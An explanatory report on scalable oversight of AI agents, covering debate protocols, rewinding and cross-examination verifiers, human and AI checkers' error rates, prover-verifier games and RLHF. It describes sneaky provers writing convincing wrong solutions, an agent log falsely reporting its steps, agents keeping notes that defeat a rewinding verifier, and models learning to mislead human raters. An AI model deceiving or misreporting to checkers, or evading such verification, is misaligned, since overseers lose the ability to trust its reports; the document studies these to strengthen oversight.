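Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that it can settle the same wide class of problems as an interactive proof, a result that still holds when the computation relies on human judgement. But their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not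 grow with the length of the argument. In the simplest version, one debater presents an argument and the judge examines only the step that the other disputes. The first debater must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time.

The number of human judgements can be large even if it does not grow. Because people disagree, another version of the protocol has A predict what share of human raters would agree with each step. In the paper's example, A is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of raters would call it clearly flawed. If B objects, raters vote, and A loses if the share who call it flawed is too far from three quarters. Small deviations could add up over a long argument, so the protocol allows only a very small gap. Even if the final probability moves no more than the individual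 judgements do, the permitted gap is 1/600, and measuring the share that precisely takes millions of ratings. The theorem describes how the required work grows, and no company could run this version as written.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Debater A says the number is prime. The honest debater, B, runs a quick standard test, which shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. A then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of those ten statements is false, but to say which, B would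 have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. B has to guess, probably challenges a true statement, and loses.

This also happened, unplanned, in earlier experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. Claim (f) could have the same problem. If the agent supports its forecast with 200 plausible steps, a second model might detect that the conclusion is overconfident but be unable to identify a bad step.

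The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making A write everything out in steps that a person could judge, so an honest B can find the bad step. This requires a lot of work from A. According to the 2025 paper, A would have to document how and why every part of a large piece of software works.

The 2025 paper proposes changing B's job. A still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but B only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than find the false one. A then chooses which to pursue and earns a reward only by correctly saying whether B's estimate is too high or too low. In the prime example, B can answer that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. A cannot find the factor either, so it cannot reliably point to a mistake in B's estimates. If A picks a range at random, it will probably pick an empty one, where B's estimate is off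 by only ten percentage points. If A repeats this in the next round, B's estimate is off by about one point. At the end, a person judges a single small claim.

The paper proves that for any strategy A might use, there is a B that limits A's average reward from lying to nearly zero, without needing vastly more computation than A. However, B's computation may have to grow in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 128 for two claims but about 10 billion for ten, so A can make only a few at a time. The proof also constructs B with a procedure nobody can run, because it requires the right answers. So the proof shows that a good B exists, but training would still have to find it.

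B's new freedom can also hurt an honest A, since B can cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. The paper therefore guarantees a win for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could mean that exactly one step is always wrong. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, ρ^d is 64 for the drug studies and 1,000 for the chain.

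The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so its errors tend to be false rejections. Mathematical proofs are the extreme case because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. The paper suggests having a proof assistant such as Lean check any proofs in an argument.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions. It is meant for training and gives a director no assurance about any particular forecast. An early version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper is from July 2026.

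### One prover, and nobody to trust

Chen and colleagues drop the truthful debater and rely on a single prover that may be lying. No protocol can do this for every task. If the result depends on every human judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. This applies to claim (e), because one wrong code makes it false.

They therefore restrict themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the human judgements is wrong. For example, checking whether a company kept within its travel budget is robust if the company spent far less than the limit. To lie about the result, a prover has to falsify more than that share of the judgements, so a random sample will probably catch it. The required sample size is proportional to 1/ε and does not depend on the total number of judgements. In one version, it also grows with the number of stages if the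 questions at each stage depend on answers from the previous stage. Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

The sample works only if the prover cannot change its story after seeing which judgements the verifier has picked. One of their protocols uses cryptography to hold the prover to its first answers, so it is secure only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use a property that AI models have and people lack. A verifier that controls the machine can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. Their protocol, from October 2026, works like this:

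1. The prover runs the computation, filling in what it says each human judgement would be, and encodes its working so that errors spread.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state and asks for one entry of the encoded working. It then restores the state and asks for another, as many times as it needs to. The prover never knows what else the verifier has asked, so it cannot tailor its answers and might as well have written the whole encoding down in advance.
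3. The verifier picks some of the human judgements at random and asks a person to make them for real.

If the result can withstand 10% of the judgements being wrong, a single run takes 18 real judgements and accepts a false result at most one time in three. Three runs take 54 and reduce that to at most one in 27. The proof holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and it uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues see the lack of cryptography as an advantage now that AI systems are finding faster algorithms for problems that cryptographers had assumed were hard. The proof depends on the prover keeping no memory across the rewind.

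In the paper's experiment, a small image classifier stood in for human judgement. It guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The task was to find its majority verdict over up to 67 million sets of six pixels from one image. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 verdicts from the classifier, regardless of the number of sets, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The prover's work took about 60 times as long as computing the answer alone.

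The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that the task required it. Guan and colleagues selected images with clear majorities, and they acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated such a majority without a prover by sampling about 80 glimpses itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the judgements than count them, but nobody has yet tested it on such a task with real human judges.

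### Cross-examination

Courts also test claims by questioning witnesses. A lawyer cross-examining the other side's witness can ask about unexpected details, and a witness who made the story up has to invent answers that fit together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow the word "cross-examination" for a protocol in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of a model that can't see each other's answers. A developer can run several copies, or use one and delete the earlier messages before each question.

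The nearest courtroom equivalent is Federal Rule of Evidence 615, which lets a party have witnesses kept out of the room while others testify. The idea is much older. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse her of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately about what kind of tree it was, and they name different ones.

Daniel could surprise each elder only once, because a witness remembers earlier questions, works out what the questioner is after and adjusts later answers to fit. A model restored to the same earlier state before each question answers the hundredth as if it were the first. Rewinding also lets the verifier calculate in advance a limit on how often a liar would pass the test, whereas a lawyer doesn't know how often a liar survives an hour of good questions.

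Courts are more forgiving of honest mistakes than the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, in which a single failed check is enough to reject a claim. Truthful witnesses get dates wrong, and a long cross-examination gives them more chances to do so, but a jury can decide that a slip does not matter.

Consistency is also weaker evidence when it comes from copies. If the elders had both said "oak", that would have given their story some support, because two people who had not agreed on a story would be unlikely to invent the same tree. But fifty copies of a model that misunderstands the accounting policy will all code a client dinner the same wrong way. Questioning copies can expose a lie the model has to improvise, but the director still has to look at some invoices to catch a shared mistake.

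Finally, the director may not be able to rewind the agent. Someone who rents a model from a provider can start a new conversation but usually cannot restore an exact state, including the random numbers behind the model's word choices. An agent can also leave itself notes in a file or send messages to other agents, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards in July 2026. The guarantee in Guan and colleagues fails if any such record survives the rewind, because the agent could then learn what the verifier had already asked, as a witness does. To question such an agent properly, the verifier would have to roll back every file and account the agent can write to. The verifier could not undo some actions, such as a payment that had already reached a supplier.

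## How well people and AI models carry out the checks

A director checking a sample of 29 invoices will catch a miscoded one only if they recognise the mistake, and a link to clause 7.2 helps only readers who open it. When researchers have tested people and AI models as checkers, both have missed a large share of the errors.

### Reading an agent's trace

An agent that works through a web browser usually leaves a trace, a running account of its steps and the reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used a research agent called Magentic-UI.

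In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, watched as closely as they liked and could step in. They got eight of nine pizza orders right, but ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three found the correct answer. The reviewer of the one faulty pizza order also missed the error, trusting a log entry that the agent had added three items when it had added two.

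The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per task with the specification and six and a half with the others. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still make a mistake, such as misreading a price.

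In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, with a tick, question mark or cross beside each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, versus 271 with the ordinary trace. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48.

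The paper's averages imply that both of those came from avoiding false rejections, and that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the ordinary trace. With only twelve participants, all these differences are uncertain. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the interface's benefit.

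The ticks probably explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had mistakenly reported it as met. In the finance report, a tick beside "a manager approved every large payment" would likewise be weak evidence if it came from the agent's own log.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

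*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation helps a person only as far as it lets them verify the answer, whereas many designers assume that people will check an answer better if the system explains itself. Suppose the answer is that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A drawing helps much less when the answer is that there is no route, because one blocked path does not rule out the others.

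Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental results to find cases where a person with AI advice did better than either the person or the AI system alone. This happened in all five experiments where the explanation made the answer checkable. It didn't happen in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did just as well without the explanation. Most of the failures used explanations that show what influenced the system, such as highlighting the words that led it to call a hotel review fake. A reader can see from those words how the system decided, but not whether the review is fake. The pattern is strong and suggests that explanations help when they make answers checkable. However, it is a weaker test of that theory, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were published.

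In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some saw only the claim, some also saw passages from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true.

| Help given | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
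| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People spent about one minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanations and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than chance. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so people who copied its verdict would have been more accurate than every group in the table. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced overreliance on ChatGPT, but they were no more accurate than with the passages alone.

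That version of ChatGPT is outdated, but a later experiment with a stronger system found the same weakness. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, showing people only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and left them no worse off than without help when its verdict was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people clearly less accurate when it was wrong. This is what Fok and Weld would predict, because people who see a verdict can copy it instead of checking the quotations.

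Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. A display that helps a new clerk may therefore hinder that clerk after six months of experience.

Current models can be persuasive on either side of a question. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the effect. Still, a director who is convinced by the agent's argument that a supplier defaulted has learned little about whether it did.

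### One step per judge

In factored evaluation, each judge sees only one step of an argument, so the rest of it cannot sway them. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this method on claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then estimated how likely a single step was to hold. The main claim was accepted only if every step passed.

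Of 49 claims, 24 were true. With the most favourable settings, chosen after the results were known, the method accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones. With a more ordinary cut-off, it accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Judges disagreed so widely about individual steps that the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates.

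Judges accepted some false claims because they saw only part of the argument. One such claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that described them as "rich kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were adults, but the evidence was scattered across it and did not fit in a short quotation. In other cases, the smaller claims sounded right but left a gap in the argument that judges did not notice. True claims failed the check when a reviewer had conveyed a view over two paragraphs without stating it.

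A more recent study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found that splitting a task into parts helps with some tasks but not others. A model divided questions into parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points for fact-finding and 25 points for questions about long texts, though the samples were small. It did not help people detect deception. The researchers suspect that the model divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the AI system in it was being deceptive. Invoice codes are easy to check in parts because each invoice stands alone, but claim (f), that a supplier will probably default, is hard to check this way because ten mild warning signs may matter only in combination.

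### How accurate AI judges are

Companies increasingly have AI models grade other models' work against a list of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared such grades with human labels on 5,003 judgements from seven public benchmarks. They used three current low-cost models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

On yes-or-no criteria, the models were right 76–79% of the time for chemistry answers and 70–80% for health advice. They did much worse when they had to give a score. On essays by language learners, they matched the human score only 14–30% of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time. On replies from AI assistants, the models matched the human score 39–55% of the time, but a program that gave every reply the same score would have matched it 60% of the time. The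 models tended to give lower scores than people did, perhaps because the human raters had conventions that the written criteria left out. An overseer will therefore get more accurate answers from a model by asking "does the quoted clause mention written notice?" than by asking it to rate the citation from 1 to 5.

Rao and Callison-Burch also list biases that earlier studies found in AI judges, which can favour an answer because of its position on the page or its length, or because they wrote it themselves.

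High agreement between judges does not rule out such problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the extreme case of two graders that pass everything, and so agree 100% of the time but catch nothing.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

Suppose that 100 of the agent's 1,000 invoice codes are wrong and a checker misses 10% of the errors, so ten wrong codes get through. A second, equally good checker that makes its mistakes independently would catch nine of those ten, leaving 1% of the errors undetected. But if the second checker misses the same errors as the first, all ten still get through, and the company gains nothing by paying for the second check.

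Real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share p of errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they coincide), then:

**share missed by both = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)**

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far errors overlap on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for a person and a model. If each checker misses 10% of errors, these correlations mean that two models both miss 6.4% of errors, and a person and a model both miss 4.7%. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlations come from answering hard questions, and checking invoices may produce a different overlap. But they suggest that a second model catches about a third of the errors that the first misses, compared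 with nine tenths if their errors were independent.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using one to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

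Judges' errors can overlap most where a judge is most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", cheap classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. When the first classifier was wrong but very confident, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too. Some of the shared "errors" may be faulty human labels, which would make the overlap look larger than it is. Still, passing a classifier's uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even though the researchers chose the cut-offs with hindsight.

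Programmers have the same problem when an agent writes both the code and its tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* points out that these tests are no longer independent evidence, because the developer has to check whether they capture what the code was meant to do. If an agent works from an approval limit of $100,000 when the real limit is $10,000, it will put the wrong limit in both the payment script and its test, and the test will pass.

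### A falling share of verified work

Catalini and colleagues model the effects of this on a whole economy. Their "verifiable share", the portion of AI output that people have the resources to verify, falls as output outgrows the hours people have for checking. Companies are then tempted, they write, to take the shortcut of using AI to verify AI, which produces false confidence because the two have the same blind spots.

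Suppose the director's staff can fully check 200 claims a day. If the agent's output grows from 1,000 claims a day to 10,000, the share they can check falls from 20% to 2%. If the company then has an AI checker review every claim and records each one as verified, the official verification rate rises to 100%. The staff still independently check only 2% of claims, but that figure no longer appears in any report.

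Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of skilled checkers may shrink, because junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing routine work that companies are automating. Jain and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that practice builds this skill, since their raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds. Catalini and colleagues do not measure how fast such skills disappear or how much unverified work companies now count as verified.

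Their warning is right about the record-keeping, but AI checks are still useful. A model that catches a third of the remaining errors for a cent a claim is well worth having. The company should report "passed by a model" and "checked by a person" as separate figures, and give the model's measured miss rate next to the first figure.

### Combining people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, a company could have each catch the other's. Jain and colleagues did this with an AI fact-checker that was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. People did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Giving them those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when they also saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations. At 91.3%, there were about 69 fewer errors than with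 the fact-checker alone, and people reviewed 15% of the sentences. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they scored.

Broader studies have not repeated the success. Across eight sets of questions, Xu and colleagues found that a model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and a person and model combined were right 69.3% of the time. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence could not be used to identify those questions. Shi and colleagues found a larger potential gain. Groups of three people scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, but nobody had a way of knowing. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, assistance and confidence measures, and even the best rule for each did 0.3 points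 worse on average than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

People corrected fewer of the model's mistakes when they had AI assistance. Without help, they gave the right answer to 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. People who first saw three possible answers from Sonnet got 20.6% of those questions right. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they could not see Sonnet's ranking. The study did not separate the effect of assistance from other differences between the groups, but the drop was similar with a second kind of help from Gemini. Accuracy over all questions barely changed, because people with assistance also copied more of the model's right answers. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice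 that its reviewers were correcting the model less often.

This evidence suggests that it is safest for the person to judge first. The director could code each sampled invoice before seeing the agent's code, and look at the second model's objections only afterwards. This takes longer than approving the agent's code at a glance, but such a quick approval would add very little.

### Dividing the checks

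People are best placed to check assumptions that depend on what they wanted. In the aquarium task, the agent usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only the user knew whether it did. People also recognised dangerous plans well. In Shi and colleagues' study, they correctly judged 89.7% of AI agents' detailed unsafe plans without help and 81–85% with help. The evidence on deception is mixed. People corrected relatively many of the model's errors in Shi and colleagues' deception tests, but the model in Xu and colleagues' study beat people on two of three tests.

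Models suit checks that cover a lot of material and produce results a person can confirm quickly. A model can compare all 1,000 invoices with the ledger and flag the twelve that look wrong, which a clerk can then check. The lack of a flag on the other 988 is much weaker evidence that they are correct, particularly if a similar model coded them. Exact comparisons, such as whether a quotation appears in a contract, should go to an ordinary program, which won't share the agent's errors of judgment.

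None of these experiments measured how often people skip checks at work, because the participants were there to check. Even so, one participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Errors were also far more common than in good bookkeeping. Half the answers in the third trace study were wrong, and nobody knows how well the same people would do if only one in 200 were wrong. Most of the other participants were crowdworkers, so the results may not hold for an accountant who has checked the same suppliers for years.

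A company can measure how well its own checkers catch errors, but when errors are rare, an ordinary sample contains too few of them. Jarmak describes a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Mixing a few dozen known errors into the normal work is a better test. Forty miscoded invoices would add 80 minutes to the director's monthly review and give a rough idea of how many real ones go unnoticed. Mistakes that auditors caught in earlier months make better test cases than invented ones, which may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

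## Training models to give answers that are easy to check

Reviewers miss fewer errors when an answer is clearly written, but developers usually train models to give answers that are correct or that raters like, and neither goal makes mistakes easy to spot. M's provider could instead train M to write answers that a weaker checker can judge.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions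 from less heavily trained models.

### How a prover-verifier game works

Cem Anil and colleagues introduced the remedy, a training game between two models, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They used it for yes-or-no questions, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted it to written solutions. In their version, the prover is a large model and the verifier a small one, typically built with about a thousandth of the computing power. The prover plays two roles. When its instructions say "helpful", it should solve the problem correctly, and when they say "sneaky", it should write a wrong solution that looks right. Each round has three steps:

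1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They know the right answers, and they use equal numbers of both kinds, written by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They hold the verifier fixed and train the prover. The helpful role earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky role earns one for solutions that are incorrect and that the verifier scores highly.
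3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, reset both models to their starting state and begin again.

The verifier trains on the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that a calculator would catch. By round 3 it was writing that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

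The exact reward matters. The software takes a batch of solutions to one problem, subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score, and calls the result v:

| Solution | Helpful role earns | Sneaky role earns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, v above zero | +v | −v |
| Incorrect, v above zero | −v | +v |
| Any solution with v at or below zero | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the helpful prover is penalised for a correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than most. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, which worked less well. The two roles soon wrote in different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

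### What counts as checkable

Kirchner and colleagues define a checkable prover formally. Let x be a problem and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 to 1. A prover h is checkable by that verifier if two conditions hold:

- **No false rejection:** for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **No false acceptance:** for every problem x and every prover s from the same family of models as h, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

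They prove that, if provers could be any function, a pair meets both conditions exactly when it is part of an equilibrium of the game. The verifier commits to its scores first, and the provers then respond as well as they can. If some wrong solution still scored above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier would do better with different scores. Real models never reach such an equilibrium, so the researchers settled for a verifier that is rarely wrong against the attacks they tried. The theorem also gives less assurance than interactive proofs, whose guarantees hold against any prover, however powerful.

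The first condition is too strict because it requires the prover to solve every problem. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. A model that solves 57% of problems could meet that standard, and an overseer would learn which solutions to rely on.

### The legibility tax

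Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are clear to a small model are also clear to people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. As the game went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the last round they did as well as they had with the starting model, which wrote clearly but solved far fewer problems. This transfer from a small model to people is the paper's most valuable result, because nobody had trained the prover on human opinions about clarity.

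The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. Ten contractors found its errors harder to spot in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The verifier also has to be much smaller than the prover, but not too small. The game worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, the prover began producing repetitive nonsense, perhaps because a model that small cannot check the work. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A provider that had M check its own drafts during training might have the same problem.

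The model trained with the game gave clearer answers but was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved half as much, and Kim and Lee put it at about 60%, compared with 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

A loss of accuracy that large can cancel the benefit of clearer answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the clearer model gets 400 wrong and the other gets 200 wrong. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the clearer model's errors and 20% of the other's, in line with OpenAI's "nearly twice as many". Then 40 wrong answers get through with either model, but the clearer one gives the company 200 fewer right answers. The 10% is invented, and OpenAI's ratio also counts false rejections, but the example shows why researchers want to make answers clearer without losing accuracy.

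### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could make the solution readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only for correctness. A translator then rewrites each solution and must keep the same final answer. A "sneaky" translator, which has the right answer, writes convincing solutions that reach a wrong one. A verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

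For each solution, the translator writes four versions, and the software measures how far the verifier's score for each is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The rewards are:

- −2 if the version changes the solver's answer;
- −2 if its score is average or below;
- plus its score if it is above average and the solver was right;
- minus its score if it is above average and the solver was wrong.

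The last rule is meant to stop the translator from making wrong answers persuasive, but its penalties make it less effective. With four versions, none can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so even the most convincing version of a wrong answer loses less than an unconvincing one, which loses 2. The translator therefore does best by being slightly more convincing than average.

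On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the accuracy was:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the earlier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The 22.3% figure probably makes the earlier game look worse than it is. Kim and Lee changed several details of that game and ran it for only four rounds, compared with eight for their own method. They also note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of the loss. The models were small and old, with 7 billion weights for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

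The larger gap is that nobody tested whether people find the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee observe that the translations became shorter and better structured, but one of their samples leaves out the step a reader needs to check. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver writes 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator lists 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but ends with 126. A reader can tell which answer is right only by doing the addition. For a finance report, the provider would have to test the translations on accountants before claiming any benefit.

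### Models that prove their answers

A trained verifier may have weaknesses that nobody has found. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, replace the trained verifier with a fixed program that a person has written and analysed. They call a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer together with a proof that the program accepts. If the program accepts proofs for a share β of the model's answers, and accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, then at least a share β − s of the answers are correct.

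Their test case was the largest number that divides two others, with the kind of certificate that shows 6 to be the answer for 84 and 30. They trained a tiny model, with 6.3 million weights, in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then trial and error against the program | 98.9% | 78.3% |
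| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A model can learn by trial and error without worked proofs, but this took millions of iterations, and it works only if the model already sometimes produces an acceptable proof. Showing the model the intermediate steps was much faster.

The model in the first row is the most accurate, but the one in the last row is more useful to an overseer. Out of 1,000 answers, the first model gets about two wrong, and the overseer can't tell which. The last model gets about 14 wrong, all of them among the 40 answers that lack a valid proof. The overseer can accept the other 960 immediately and send only those 40 for a full check, which will find that about 26 are right.

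The method needs a separate model for each task and someone to write the checking program. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts such hand-written verifiers with learned ones, which can handle tasks that nobody knows how to write a checking program for. M's provider could write a checking program for claim (c), that the payment schedule meets all constraints and no cheaper schedule exists, but not for claim (f), that a supplier will probably default.

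Training models on whether a program accepts their output has spread well beyond mathematics, and Amit and colleagues list medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics among the fields that use it. But if the program checks only the final answer, the reward is the same as the one that made the model's solutions unintelligible in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. A provider that wants checkable output has to make the reward depend on the proof as well.

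### Learning to persuade

A model rewarded for convincing a checker may learn to be convincing without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In this common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

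Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge answers about long stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge programs in ten minutes each. For programs, the training reward was passing two easy tests, because the students mostly wrote easy tests themselves. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
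|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
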